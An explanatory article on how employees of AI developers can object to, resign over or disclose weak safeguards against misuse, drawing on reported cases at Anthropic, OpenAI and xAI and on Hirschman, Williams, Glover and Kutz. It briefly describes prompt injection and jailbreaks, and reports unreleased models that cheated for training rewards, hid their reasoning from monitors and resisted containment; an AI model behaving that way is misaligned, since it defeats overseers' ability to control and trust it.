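# Whistleblowing and Protest over AI Developers' Safeguards against Misuse

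## Misuse, safeguards and the choices open to an employee

Companies that build AI systems also decide how hard those systems are to misuse. They train models to refuse some requests, watch accounts for signs of crime, and withhold certain models from the public. Some employees and close outside observers conclude that a company is doing too little. They can object, refuse a task, resign, pass on information, organise with colleagues or protest in public. Which of these makes sense depends on the kind of harm they fear, what they know that others do not, and whether the company has broken any law.

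### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. Someone who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails is misusing it. If the chatbot invents a drug dose for a parent, that is an accident, since nobody meant harm. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, likewise separates "malicious use" from "malfunctions", which include both unreliable output and loss of control.

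Prompt injection is a borderline case of misuse. An attacker hides instructions in text that somebody else's AI system will read, and the system then acts against its operator's wishes. This still counts as misuse because a person planned the harm. The distinction between misuse and loss of human control matters when interpreting employees' public statements. Many recent resignations from AI companies were over loss of control, and a researcher who left for that reason may have had no complaint about the company's defences against fraudsters or spies.

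The plainest examples of misuse come from criminals. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another, using AI agents for nearly all of the work, broke into a software provider and from there took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

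States misuse these systems too. Anthropic linked one group to Russian espionage based on its methods and targets, which included Ukrainian ministries and makers of drone parts. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

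These spies had no agreement with Anthropic and had to get around its defences, but a state can also buy access under contract and then misuse it. Suppose an interior ministry licenses a model to summarise emergency calls, then uses it to pick out protest organisers from intercepted messages. The company knows who the customer is and may have relaxed its usual filters for the agreed use, so protection against misuse depends mostly on the contract and on someone being willing to enforce it. Or suppose an image generator's own rules let users generate sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The filters are then working as designed, and an employee who objects is objecting to the rules themselves.

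### Safeguards, and who can inspect them

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse. Outsiders can see much more of some of the main safeguards than of others.

| Safeguard | How it works | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developers train the model to decline harmful requests | Anyone with an account can try requests, as far as the terms of service allow |
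| Filters | Separate programs scan requests and answers and block some of them | That a block happened; not the threshold, nor what slips through |
| Account monitoring | Automated tools and investigators look for suspicious use and ban accounts | Only what the company publishes |
| Release limits | The company delays a model, offers it to selected users, or keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private | Whether the model is available; seldom the full test results behind the decision |
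| Contract terms | Usage policies and customer agreements forbid certain uses | Published policies; rarely the individual agreements or their enforcement |

None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, as Bengio and colleagues note, and developers respond by layering several safeguards. A failure in one filter is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless. The company's other safeguards are better evidence, but outsiders are badly placed to assess them.

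*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who tests a model may lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for such work. The report also cites an index that scored 14 major developers on disclosure in 2024. They averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures taken against those risks.

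Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. This is evidence that monitoring happens, but the figure does not show how many offending accounts the company missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether 832 is a good result.

The company's September 2026 account raises a similar difficulty. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), none of the cases Anthropic described involved misuse of its most capable model families, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic also says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have worked, but fewer criminals may have had access to those models, or the ones who did may have been better at hiding. Readers can't separate these explanations using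 the published account, but an employee with the access records and detection logs could start to.

Outsiders can study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in far more depth than closed ones. But the developer cannot recall them, users can strip out their safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors how they are used on private machines. The main safeguard is therefore the decision whether to release the model, so an employee's objection is most useful before release.

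### Why insiders often learn of a gap first

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a developer's practices. Insiders may see a model's test results before its release, the requests that a filter failed to catch, or an exception that a sales team negotiated for a large customer. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep information secret, which widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. For that reason, Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article mainly about discrimination by algorithms, treats whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy.

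Evidence from other fields offers some support. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing. However, the figure covers only people who came forward, so it cannot show how many outsiders noticed the same problem or how many insiders noticed and kept quiet.

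Bommasani and colleagues observe, in apparent contradiction, that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify technological harms. The two claims are compatible because victims and the people who help them encounter the harm, while the weakness that allowed it may have been recorded in an internal test report months earlier. The Russian espionage case partly fits this pattern. In July 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published an account of the group's technique for theft through hotel WiFi. Anthropic had the record of what the group had asked Claude to do, and described it that September.

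### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for what a dissatisfied member of an organisation can do come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organisation by objecting to what it does, which he called voice. He described voice as ranging from "faint grumbling to violent protest". Managers learn that something is wrong when people leave, and they also learn what it is when people object.

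Hirschman expected easy exit to weaken voice, and gave the example of a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school loses the people who could have said where it was failing, and because it is publicly funded, their departure gives it little financial reason to improve. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer's most safety-minded engineers leave for other jobs, the company may face less internal criticism without becoming any safer.

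Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment that keeps members in an organization when they could leave. Hirschman claimed that it delays exit and can strengthen voice. Loyal members stay in the hope of reform, so they have the time and the motive to press for it. Their complaints also carry more weight because they might still leave.

The scheme needs some adjustment for employees, because Hirschman built much of it around customers. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he explained that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty was present, while voice took time and effort. He came to think he had underrated voice in some situations, including ones where the effort of speaking up becomes a benefit. An employee with a salary, colleagues and shares in the company also has something to lose by leaving. Managers have power over staff that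 shops lack over customers, and they may see an objection as disloyalty. A loyal employee can then stay silent, which is why later scholars added a category for people who see the problem but stay and say nothing.

Someone who thinks a developer's safeguards are too weak has six active responses available, and most fit easily into Hirschman's scheme. Internal objection, in which an employee tells a manager, a safety team or the board that a safeguard is inadequate and asks for a change, is voice. Open refusal, in which an employee stays in the job but openly declines a specific task on moral grounds, is also voice, with a small element of exit because the employee withdraws from one piece of work. Resignation is exit. A person who leaves without comment gives the company no signal beyond the departure itself, while one who publishes the reasons combines exit with voice.

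Disclosure is a form of voice that conveys information. Whistleblowing, its best-known form, is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A report to the board about a suppressed test result is therefore both an internal objection and whistleblowing. Employees can disclose information whether they stay or leave. Christopher Wylie had already left the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica when he described how it harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. The concern was misuse of personal data, and the firm denied wrongdoing. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure. Katyal counts Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers who risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

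Joint action by staff, such as a petition or an open letter, is collective voice. Critics of Hirschman complained that he had neglected the difficulty of getting people to act together. That difficulty is serious here, because every employee who wants stronger safeguards gains if a petition succeeds, but only those who sign it take the risk. Staff who threaten to resign together use the prospect of exit to strengthen their voice. Outside protest comes from people who have never belonged to the organisation and so have no job there to leave. Demonstrations and lawsuits are forms of voice, while a boycott is exit by customers, the case Hirschman began with.

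Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Hirschman acknowledged in 1993 that this did not fit his earlier account, in which voice falls as exit rises. A resignation at an AI company might therefore quiet an internal argument or start one.

### Dangerous but lawful

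An employee who finds that a bank is falsifying its accounts can name the rule it has broken. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblower programme has a large body of securities law behind it, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. An employee who finds weak safeguards against AI misuse can seldom name a broken rule. Someone who commits fraud with a chatbot has broken the law, but it is much less clear whether the company that made the chatbot has, because few rules fix how good a filter has to be. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues describe such efforts as still largely voluntary, with a small number of jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. A company that releases a model without following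 its own safety policy may create an obvious risk and, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, violate no existing law.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose new model outperforms its competitors' models. A routine internal test shows that, with a little prompting to get past its refusals, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees believe are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that the company has done anything illegal before a disaster occurs, though they think a prosecutor might succeed with some charge afterward because the US has some very broad criminal laws.

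The hypothetical includes a false public statement, which makes the employee's position easier than it might be. The company could instead release the same model with the same flimsy safeguards and say nothing about its tests, or admit that some risk remains. The danger to everyone else would be the same, but the employee would lose the most promising thing to report.

Law often lags behind technology in this way. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. By the time the courts settled this, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005.

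The law has tended to protect employees only when they report illegal conduct. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content, recipient and grounds, and many existing statutes require the content to be a violation of law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that California's general whistleblower statute does not cover serious risks to public safety where no law has been broken. In a 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks in general, not only misuse, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary protections were insufficient because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

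A California law in force since the start of 2026 protects certain AI whistleblowers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, but OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the law does not go far enough. Bullock and Arnold favour wider protection but warn that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor. They also accept that fears of highly speculative harms will probably stay unprotected. An employee who cannot point to a violation has to show that the danger is real and specific, which means showing that the safeguards are inadequate for what the model can do.

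## How an employee judges that safeguards fall short

One failed filter is weak evidence that safeguards fall short. An engineer who sees a request for malware get through also needs to know how often this happens, what the other safeguards catch, and how much failure is acceptable, and few employees know all of that.

### What insiders can see

Test results are the most direct evidence, but they need interpretation. In the safety report for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) reported that 97% of o3's answers did not break its content rules on a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. If, as a simplification, each new attempt at a harmful request had an independent 3% chance of working, a user who kept trying would have a better than even chance of success after 23 attempts, unless account monitoring caught them first. An employee who knows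 how quickly monitoring bans persistent users can therefore interpret the 97% much better than one who has only the score.

The time allowed for testing affects how far anyone should trust the results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that with more time, evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous capability, or to overstate one because they could not re-run the test. A tester who finds something alarming in four days should therefore be a little less sure of that finding, and more worried about what else they may have missed.

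Staffing is easier to observe. The safety team at xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, was responsible for preventing major harms such as users building cyberweapons. For most of 2025 it had two or three people, while similar teams at rivals had dozens, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but smaller changes can mislead. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* noted that OpenAI dissolved a seven-person "mission alignment" team in early 2026. That team worked on keeping the development of very advanced AI true to the company's mission, so closing it is weak evidence about safeguards against misuse.

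Counts of abuse reports, like counts of banned accounts, are ambiguous. A rising count can mean more abuse or better detection, and a company that reports no abuse may not be looking for it. Individual enforcement decisions can reveal more. If sales managers keep overruling investigators who recommend banning a large customer, an employee who has read the case files knows something about the company's priorities that the totals don't show.

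### Which standard to apply

The company's own published commitments are the easiest standard to argue from, because its managers have already accepted them. In California, a large developer that violates its own safety framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although the law leaves it unclear what counts as one. But the frameworks promise little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it is hard to catch a company breaking a promise to consider something. (The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a low one does not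 prove that the safeguards themselves are weak.)

Companies can also rewrite their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles severe risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. An employee worried about propaganda could no longer cite that commitment, even though propaganda was just as dangerous as before.

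Comparing a company with its rivals shows what is feasible. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so infeasibility is a poor excuse for much of the shortfall. But rivals can all be lax at once. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards sink across the industry.

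An absolute standard avoids that problem. The company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then shows that its safeguards keep the risk below that level. A hypothetical limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone kill a thousand people. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit, and many relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable". The employee then has to supply the number, and careful colleagues could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. This standard matters most to potential victims, but it is the hardest to win an argument with. An employee has a stronger case when the company has broken a commitment and the breach also makes a serious harm more likely.

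### OpenAI's shortened tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The concern was largely misuse, including help with biological weapons. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless". The best argument for a longer window is that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the earlier six-month period, as insiders said in *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

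A more specific complaint was about fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on specialised material to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, praised the commitment in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* and said no other company had made it, but he found limited evidence that OpenAI was following through. Insiders also objected that testers were working on checkpoints, unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version the public would get.

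OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that the company followed best practices.

The safety report that OpenAI published with o3 a few days later partly settles this. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, tested early checkpoints for 15 days. Outside assessors also received the final launch candidates, and US and UK government institutes had early access to test for biological and cyber capabilities, among others. OpenAI concluded that o3 fell below its "High" risk threshold in every category it tracked. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had worked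 "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have led to higher performance.

So at least one outside group had little time for testing. METR had 15 days, but it was measuring how well the models act on their own, which has more to do with control than misuse, and OpenAI's own misuse testers may have had a different amount of time. Fifteen days also looks long compared with the time that evaluators later got for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The complaint about checkpoints was overstated if it meant that nobody outside OpenAI tested the final version. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its own commitments, partly because o3 was the first model it launched under the revised framework.

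Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level for biological risk and said it was increasing its testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, the company ran fine-tuning tests for biological and cyber misuse, and outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods. These are the tests that insiders had found missing, but OpenAI had a strong reason to run them even without complaints, because users can retrain an open-weight model.

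### Abuse material at xAI

The September 2025 accounts from xAI were entirely about misuse. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former employees, including annotation workers, who label Grok's material to improve the chatbot. Twelve described large volumes of explicit content, including users' requests for child sexual abuse material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Staff said Grok had produced child sexual abuse material in some instances, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025), published a day later.

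Grok's outputs show that its safeguards failed. Requests alone would show only attempted misuse, which every large developer faces. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* notes that xAI had filed no reports for 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, while OpenAI and Anthropic had. Rivals with stricter rules on sexual content were finding cases, so it seems unlikely that xAI had none.

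Later reporting broadly supported the workers' account. Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI had first told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, to avoid teaching Grok to make it, but had dropped this rule by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. Safety staff at X, the social network that hosts Grok, repeatedly warned management about illegal images but struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. xAI did not answer the Post's questions. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal.

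By then outsiders could count the images themselves, because xAI had built its image editor into X in December. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images that about 23,000 appeared to depict children. These figures show that the weakness was real and large, though they cannot confirm what any annotator saw months earlier.

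Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok in November 2026. The states' claims are still unproven. Oregon alleges that xAI filed more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation from 2025 on, but that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information. If so, the rise in reports from zero overstates how much the company improved. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replied that offenders had worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, that it had promptly tightened them, and that classifiers screen every prompt and image. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the company had sued a South Carolina user over child sexual abuse material in July.

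### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, a lot for a news story but too few to show how common the view is among staff.

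Nearly all the reasons given were about controlling the models. Sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, that cheated to earn rewards during training, and that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The reasons related to misuse only indirectly. For example, the models had become much better at cybersecurity, which would also make them more useful to criminals. Some people favoured keeping the most advanced models inside the companies. This would stop most outsiders from misusing them but do little about a model that deceives its own developers.

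Anthropic made a similar point in its reply, saying that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company specifically addressed misuse in its reply, and the Axios report is weak evidence that either company's defences against criminals are inadequate.

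### Why insiders misjudge

A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety details were "very siloed" and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Someone in that position can underestimate or overestimate the safeguards. An engineer who sees a filter fail, but not the monitoring that catches the same users an hour later, will think the safeguards are weaker than they are. A colleague in monitoring sees only the abuse that the system detects, and may think they are stronger than they are. Either can easily check by asking the other team, through an internal reporting system if necessary.

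Teams also compete for staff, computing power and a say over launch dates. A safety team that keeps losing these disputes may start to see every shortcut as negligence, while a product team may take every warning as a bid for influence. Personnel disputes are especially hard for uninvolved colleagues to interpret. OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The stated reason was sexual discrimination, which she denies. A colleague who knows only this much should not draw a confident conclusion about the safeguards.

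Equity usually gives employees a motive to judge their company's safeguards adequate, and a large stake makes that motive strong. Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million of equity at risk when he left OpenAI, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. He left more over the risks of very advanced AI than over misuse. An employee who is about to join a competitor has a motive to judge the safeguards inadequate.

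Social pressure can distort an employee's judgment of the safeguards. People often join a developer because they trust its leaders, and doubting them can feel disloyal. If everyone keeps their doubts private, each person can mistake the others' silence for confidence. Alarm can also spread through a group of close friends, who may all be relying on one person's account.

### How far one warning sign should move someone

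The numbers in this example are invented. An employee thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's safeguards are inadequate, then learns that management has cut the testing time for the next model. The employee judges that such a cut is three times as likely if the safeguards are inadequate (60%) as if they are adequate (20%).

Imagine 100 companies in this position. Twenty have inadequate safeguards, and 12 of those show the sign. Eighty have adequate safeguards, and 16 of those show it too. Of the 28 companies with the sign, 12 have inadequate safeguards, which is about 43%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

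prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, and 3/(3 + 4) ≈ 43%

The employee's estimate of the probability that the safeguards are inadequate has more than doubled, but they are still more likely adequate than not. The size of the increase depends heavily on the factor of three, which a company's explanation can lower. If automation lets careful developers test faster, as OpenAI argued, they will cut testing time almost as often as careless ones, and the factor will fall towards 1.

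Suppose a second colleague raises a concern. If this colleague has independently found another sign that is three times more likely when safeguards are inadequate, the odds rise to 9/4, a probability of about 69%. But if the colleague is only repeating the first story, the factor is close to 1, because they would probably repeat it whether or not the safeguards were adequate, and the employee should stay near 43%. A colleague who heard the same rumour but checked part of it might justify a factor of 1.2, which gives about 47%.

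According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the many outlets that carried the OpenAI story were relaying one Financial Times article based on eight people, so reading another version should not have changed anyone's mind. METR's remark about its limited time was stronger evidence because METR was describing its own work. Retelling can also inflate a claim. AIWI wrote in its summary that more than 30 xAI workers had reported that Grok produced abuse material, but that was the number interviewed, and only twelve had described explicit content. A reader who took the summary for a new and larger set of witnesses would count the same interviews twice and overstate how many workers had described such material.

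## The moral arguments for staying and for leaving

Someone who concludes that a company's safeguards really are too weak still has to decide whether to go on working there. The same employee may be strengthening the safeguards and helping to build the product that criminals misuse, and resigning ends both kinds of work. (Open refusal of a specific task is a third course.)

### What staying can achieve

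The simplest reason to stay is that the work protects people. An investigator who bans a fraudster's account spares that fraudster's next victims, whatever she thinks of the company's leaders. Outsiders could not do this work because they cannot see the logs or close accounts.

Employees may also influence decisions outside their own job. Remmelt Ellen's forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against working at the leading developers. A commenter argued in response that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a few persistent worriers can make the whole organisation more careful. The commenter added that managers can dismiss a safety specialist's worries more easily than an engineer's, because worrying is the specialist's job. Ellen and the commenter were writing mainly about loss of control, but this point applies equally to misuse.

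Someone who stays may also be able to give early warning of a serious gap in the safeguards. This is a much better reason for a senior tester to stay than for a new recruit, since companies can restrict their most sensitive results to a few trusted people. A warning is also hard to repeat, because managers may keep a known whistleblower away from sensitive work. The employee therefore has a reason to wait for better evidence, and may wait too long.

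Finally, people say that if they left, someone less careful would take the job. Philosophers have examined this argument for decades, mostly using weapons research as the example.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains their family, which includes small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that refusing will not close the laboratory, and that the job will certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

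Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. By that standard George should take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams doubted this answer, but he objected mainly to how utilitarians reach it. They leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. If George takes the job, chemical weapons become his own project rather than his rival's. Integrity, in this sense, means acting in line with one's deepest commitments, and the utilitarian asks George to treat a commitment he has built his life around as one more drawback to weigh.

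A utilitarian can account for part of this. Breaking a lifelong commitment is painful, and it may end decades of good that George would have done because of it, such as protesting or persuading others. Those losses count against taking the job, but they will not always outweigh the benefits, and Williams would say that weighing them against the benefits misses the point.

The story also assumes things that a real employee seldom knows. The rival has to be available, as capable as George, and more zealous, and George has to behave differently from the rival in the job. People easily forget the last condition, but if George works as hard as the rival would have, the laboratory gets the same weapons. If he works so slowly that the laboratory fires him, the rival gets the job anyway. George does some good only if he works more slowly than the rival would but fast enough to keep the job.

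An engineer at an AI company who says that a less careful person would replace her should be able to name decisions the two would make differently, such as whether to launch an image editor before anyone has tested it for abuse. If she can't, the fact that she would be replaced shows only that leaving would do little good, not that staying does any good.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the scientist's excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In the Polish edition, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), he observes that the same excuse would cover a contract killer or a gas chamber overseer, since someone can always be found for such jobs. Few people would accept it in those cases, but it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

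Glover separates the claim that one person makes only a tiny difference from the claim that one person makes none. He argues against the first by imagining 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total loss, which is one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

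A large company divides work similarly. If 200 people contribute equally to a feature that enables $10 million of fraud, each person's share is $50,000, even if nobody could trace any particular theft to one engineer.

Sharing out the harm does not settle George's case, because the total harm stays the same if a rival would take the job instead. Glover therefore considers side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without seeming hypocritical. Taking the job and secretly working slowly requires constant deception, which may spread into the rest of the scientist's life.

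Williams thought George's example would influence almost nobody, since his position is not public enough and most people in his field have probably made up their minds. Glover also accepts that an obscure scientist has little effect, unlike someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Most AI employees are closer to George than to Russell, though those with a reputation in their field have more influence than George does. Small effects can build on one another, in what Glover calls spirals. His example is a small political party whose extra votes this year persuade more people to vote for it next time. Refusals might spread among engineers in the same way, although nobody can say in advance how many it would take.

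Glover admits that side effects will sometimes favour taking the job, for instance when an unknown scientist has a large family and no other prospects. He also criticises what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer, who said that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, but not through them. Someone who follows it may avoid taking part in wrongdoing but leave other people worse off. Glover argues that we can admire such a person's character and still think the decision was wrong.

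The argument that staying leads to a better outcome is convincing in a thought experiment, where the consequences are known. In a real job, employees have to estimate the consequences, and they keep their salary only if they decide to stay. Firmly refusing to do certain kinds of work sometimes leads to a worse outcome, but it also protects people from acting on estimates biased by self-interest.

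### Degrees of complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out the philosopher Christopher Kutz's principle that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz argues that each airman who intentionally took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden is accountable for the firestorm. By this principle, George would be accountable for the laboratory's weapons even if his rival would have made more of them.

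Employees often reply that they have only a small role and don't share the company's aims. Kutz answers with two cases. In the first, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts them in land mines as well as consumer goods. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and that has likely military uses. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks both are complicit, because their daily work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

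Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Some people are so good at rationalising that they feel no tension between "I only work in the lab" and the weapons. She prefers to test whether a person's description of their job is coherent given the institution's rules and aims. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge whose professional role depended on the SS's own norms. This test suits companies better, because it doesn't excuse employees more the more they deceive themselves.

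Kutz's principle applies more clearly to some kinds of AI misuse than to others. If a company knowingly sells a model to an interior ministry that uses it to pick out protesters, the staff who adapt the model are taking part in that project. But when a thief gets past the company's filters, the company and the thief have no common project. An employee might still be blameworthy for leaving the filters weak, but it is hard to argue that she joined in the theft.

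Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, deal with such cases better because they treat blame as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility requires that the person acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. An employee therefore cannot escape blame by taking care not to look at the abuse reports. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, combines the factors like this:

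blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose that a company's rules let users make sexualised pictures of real people without consent, and that the badness of this wrong is 8 out of 10. One manager wrote the rule and one engineer keeps the servers running. Both know about the pictures and act freely, so each has a responsibility of 1, and neither wants the pictures made. If the manager's contribution is 0.5 and the engineer's is 0.05, multiplying the numbers gives him a score of 4 and her a score of 0.4. His score rises if he wants the pictures made because they attract users, and hers falls to zero if she could not have known about them. These numbers are invented and could not be measured precisely, but the formula shows why two employees of the same company can have very different reasons to leave.

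Engineers whom a company could replace contribute less to a wrong, but they still contribute. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some of the ways events could have gone, but not in others. A backup assassin's contribution is potentially essential, since the first assassin might miss. Likewise, a replaceable engineer is still one of the people through whom the harm might come about. A review of *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, published under the book's title, describes a similar puzzle about a dealer who sells a rifle to an assassin who could have bought one from another shop. The dealer makes a difference in one sense but not in another.

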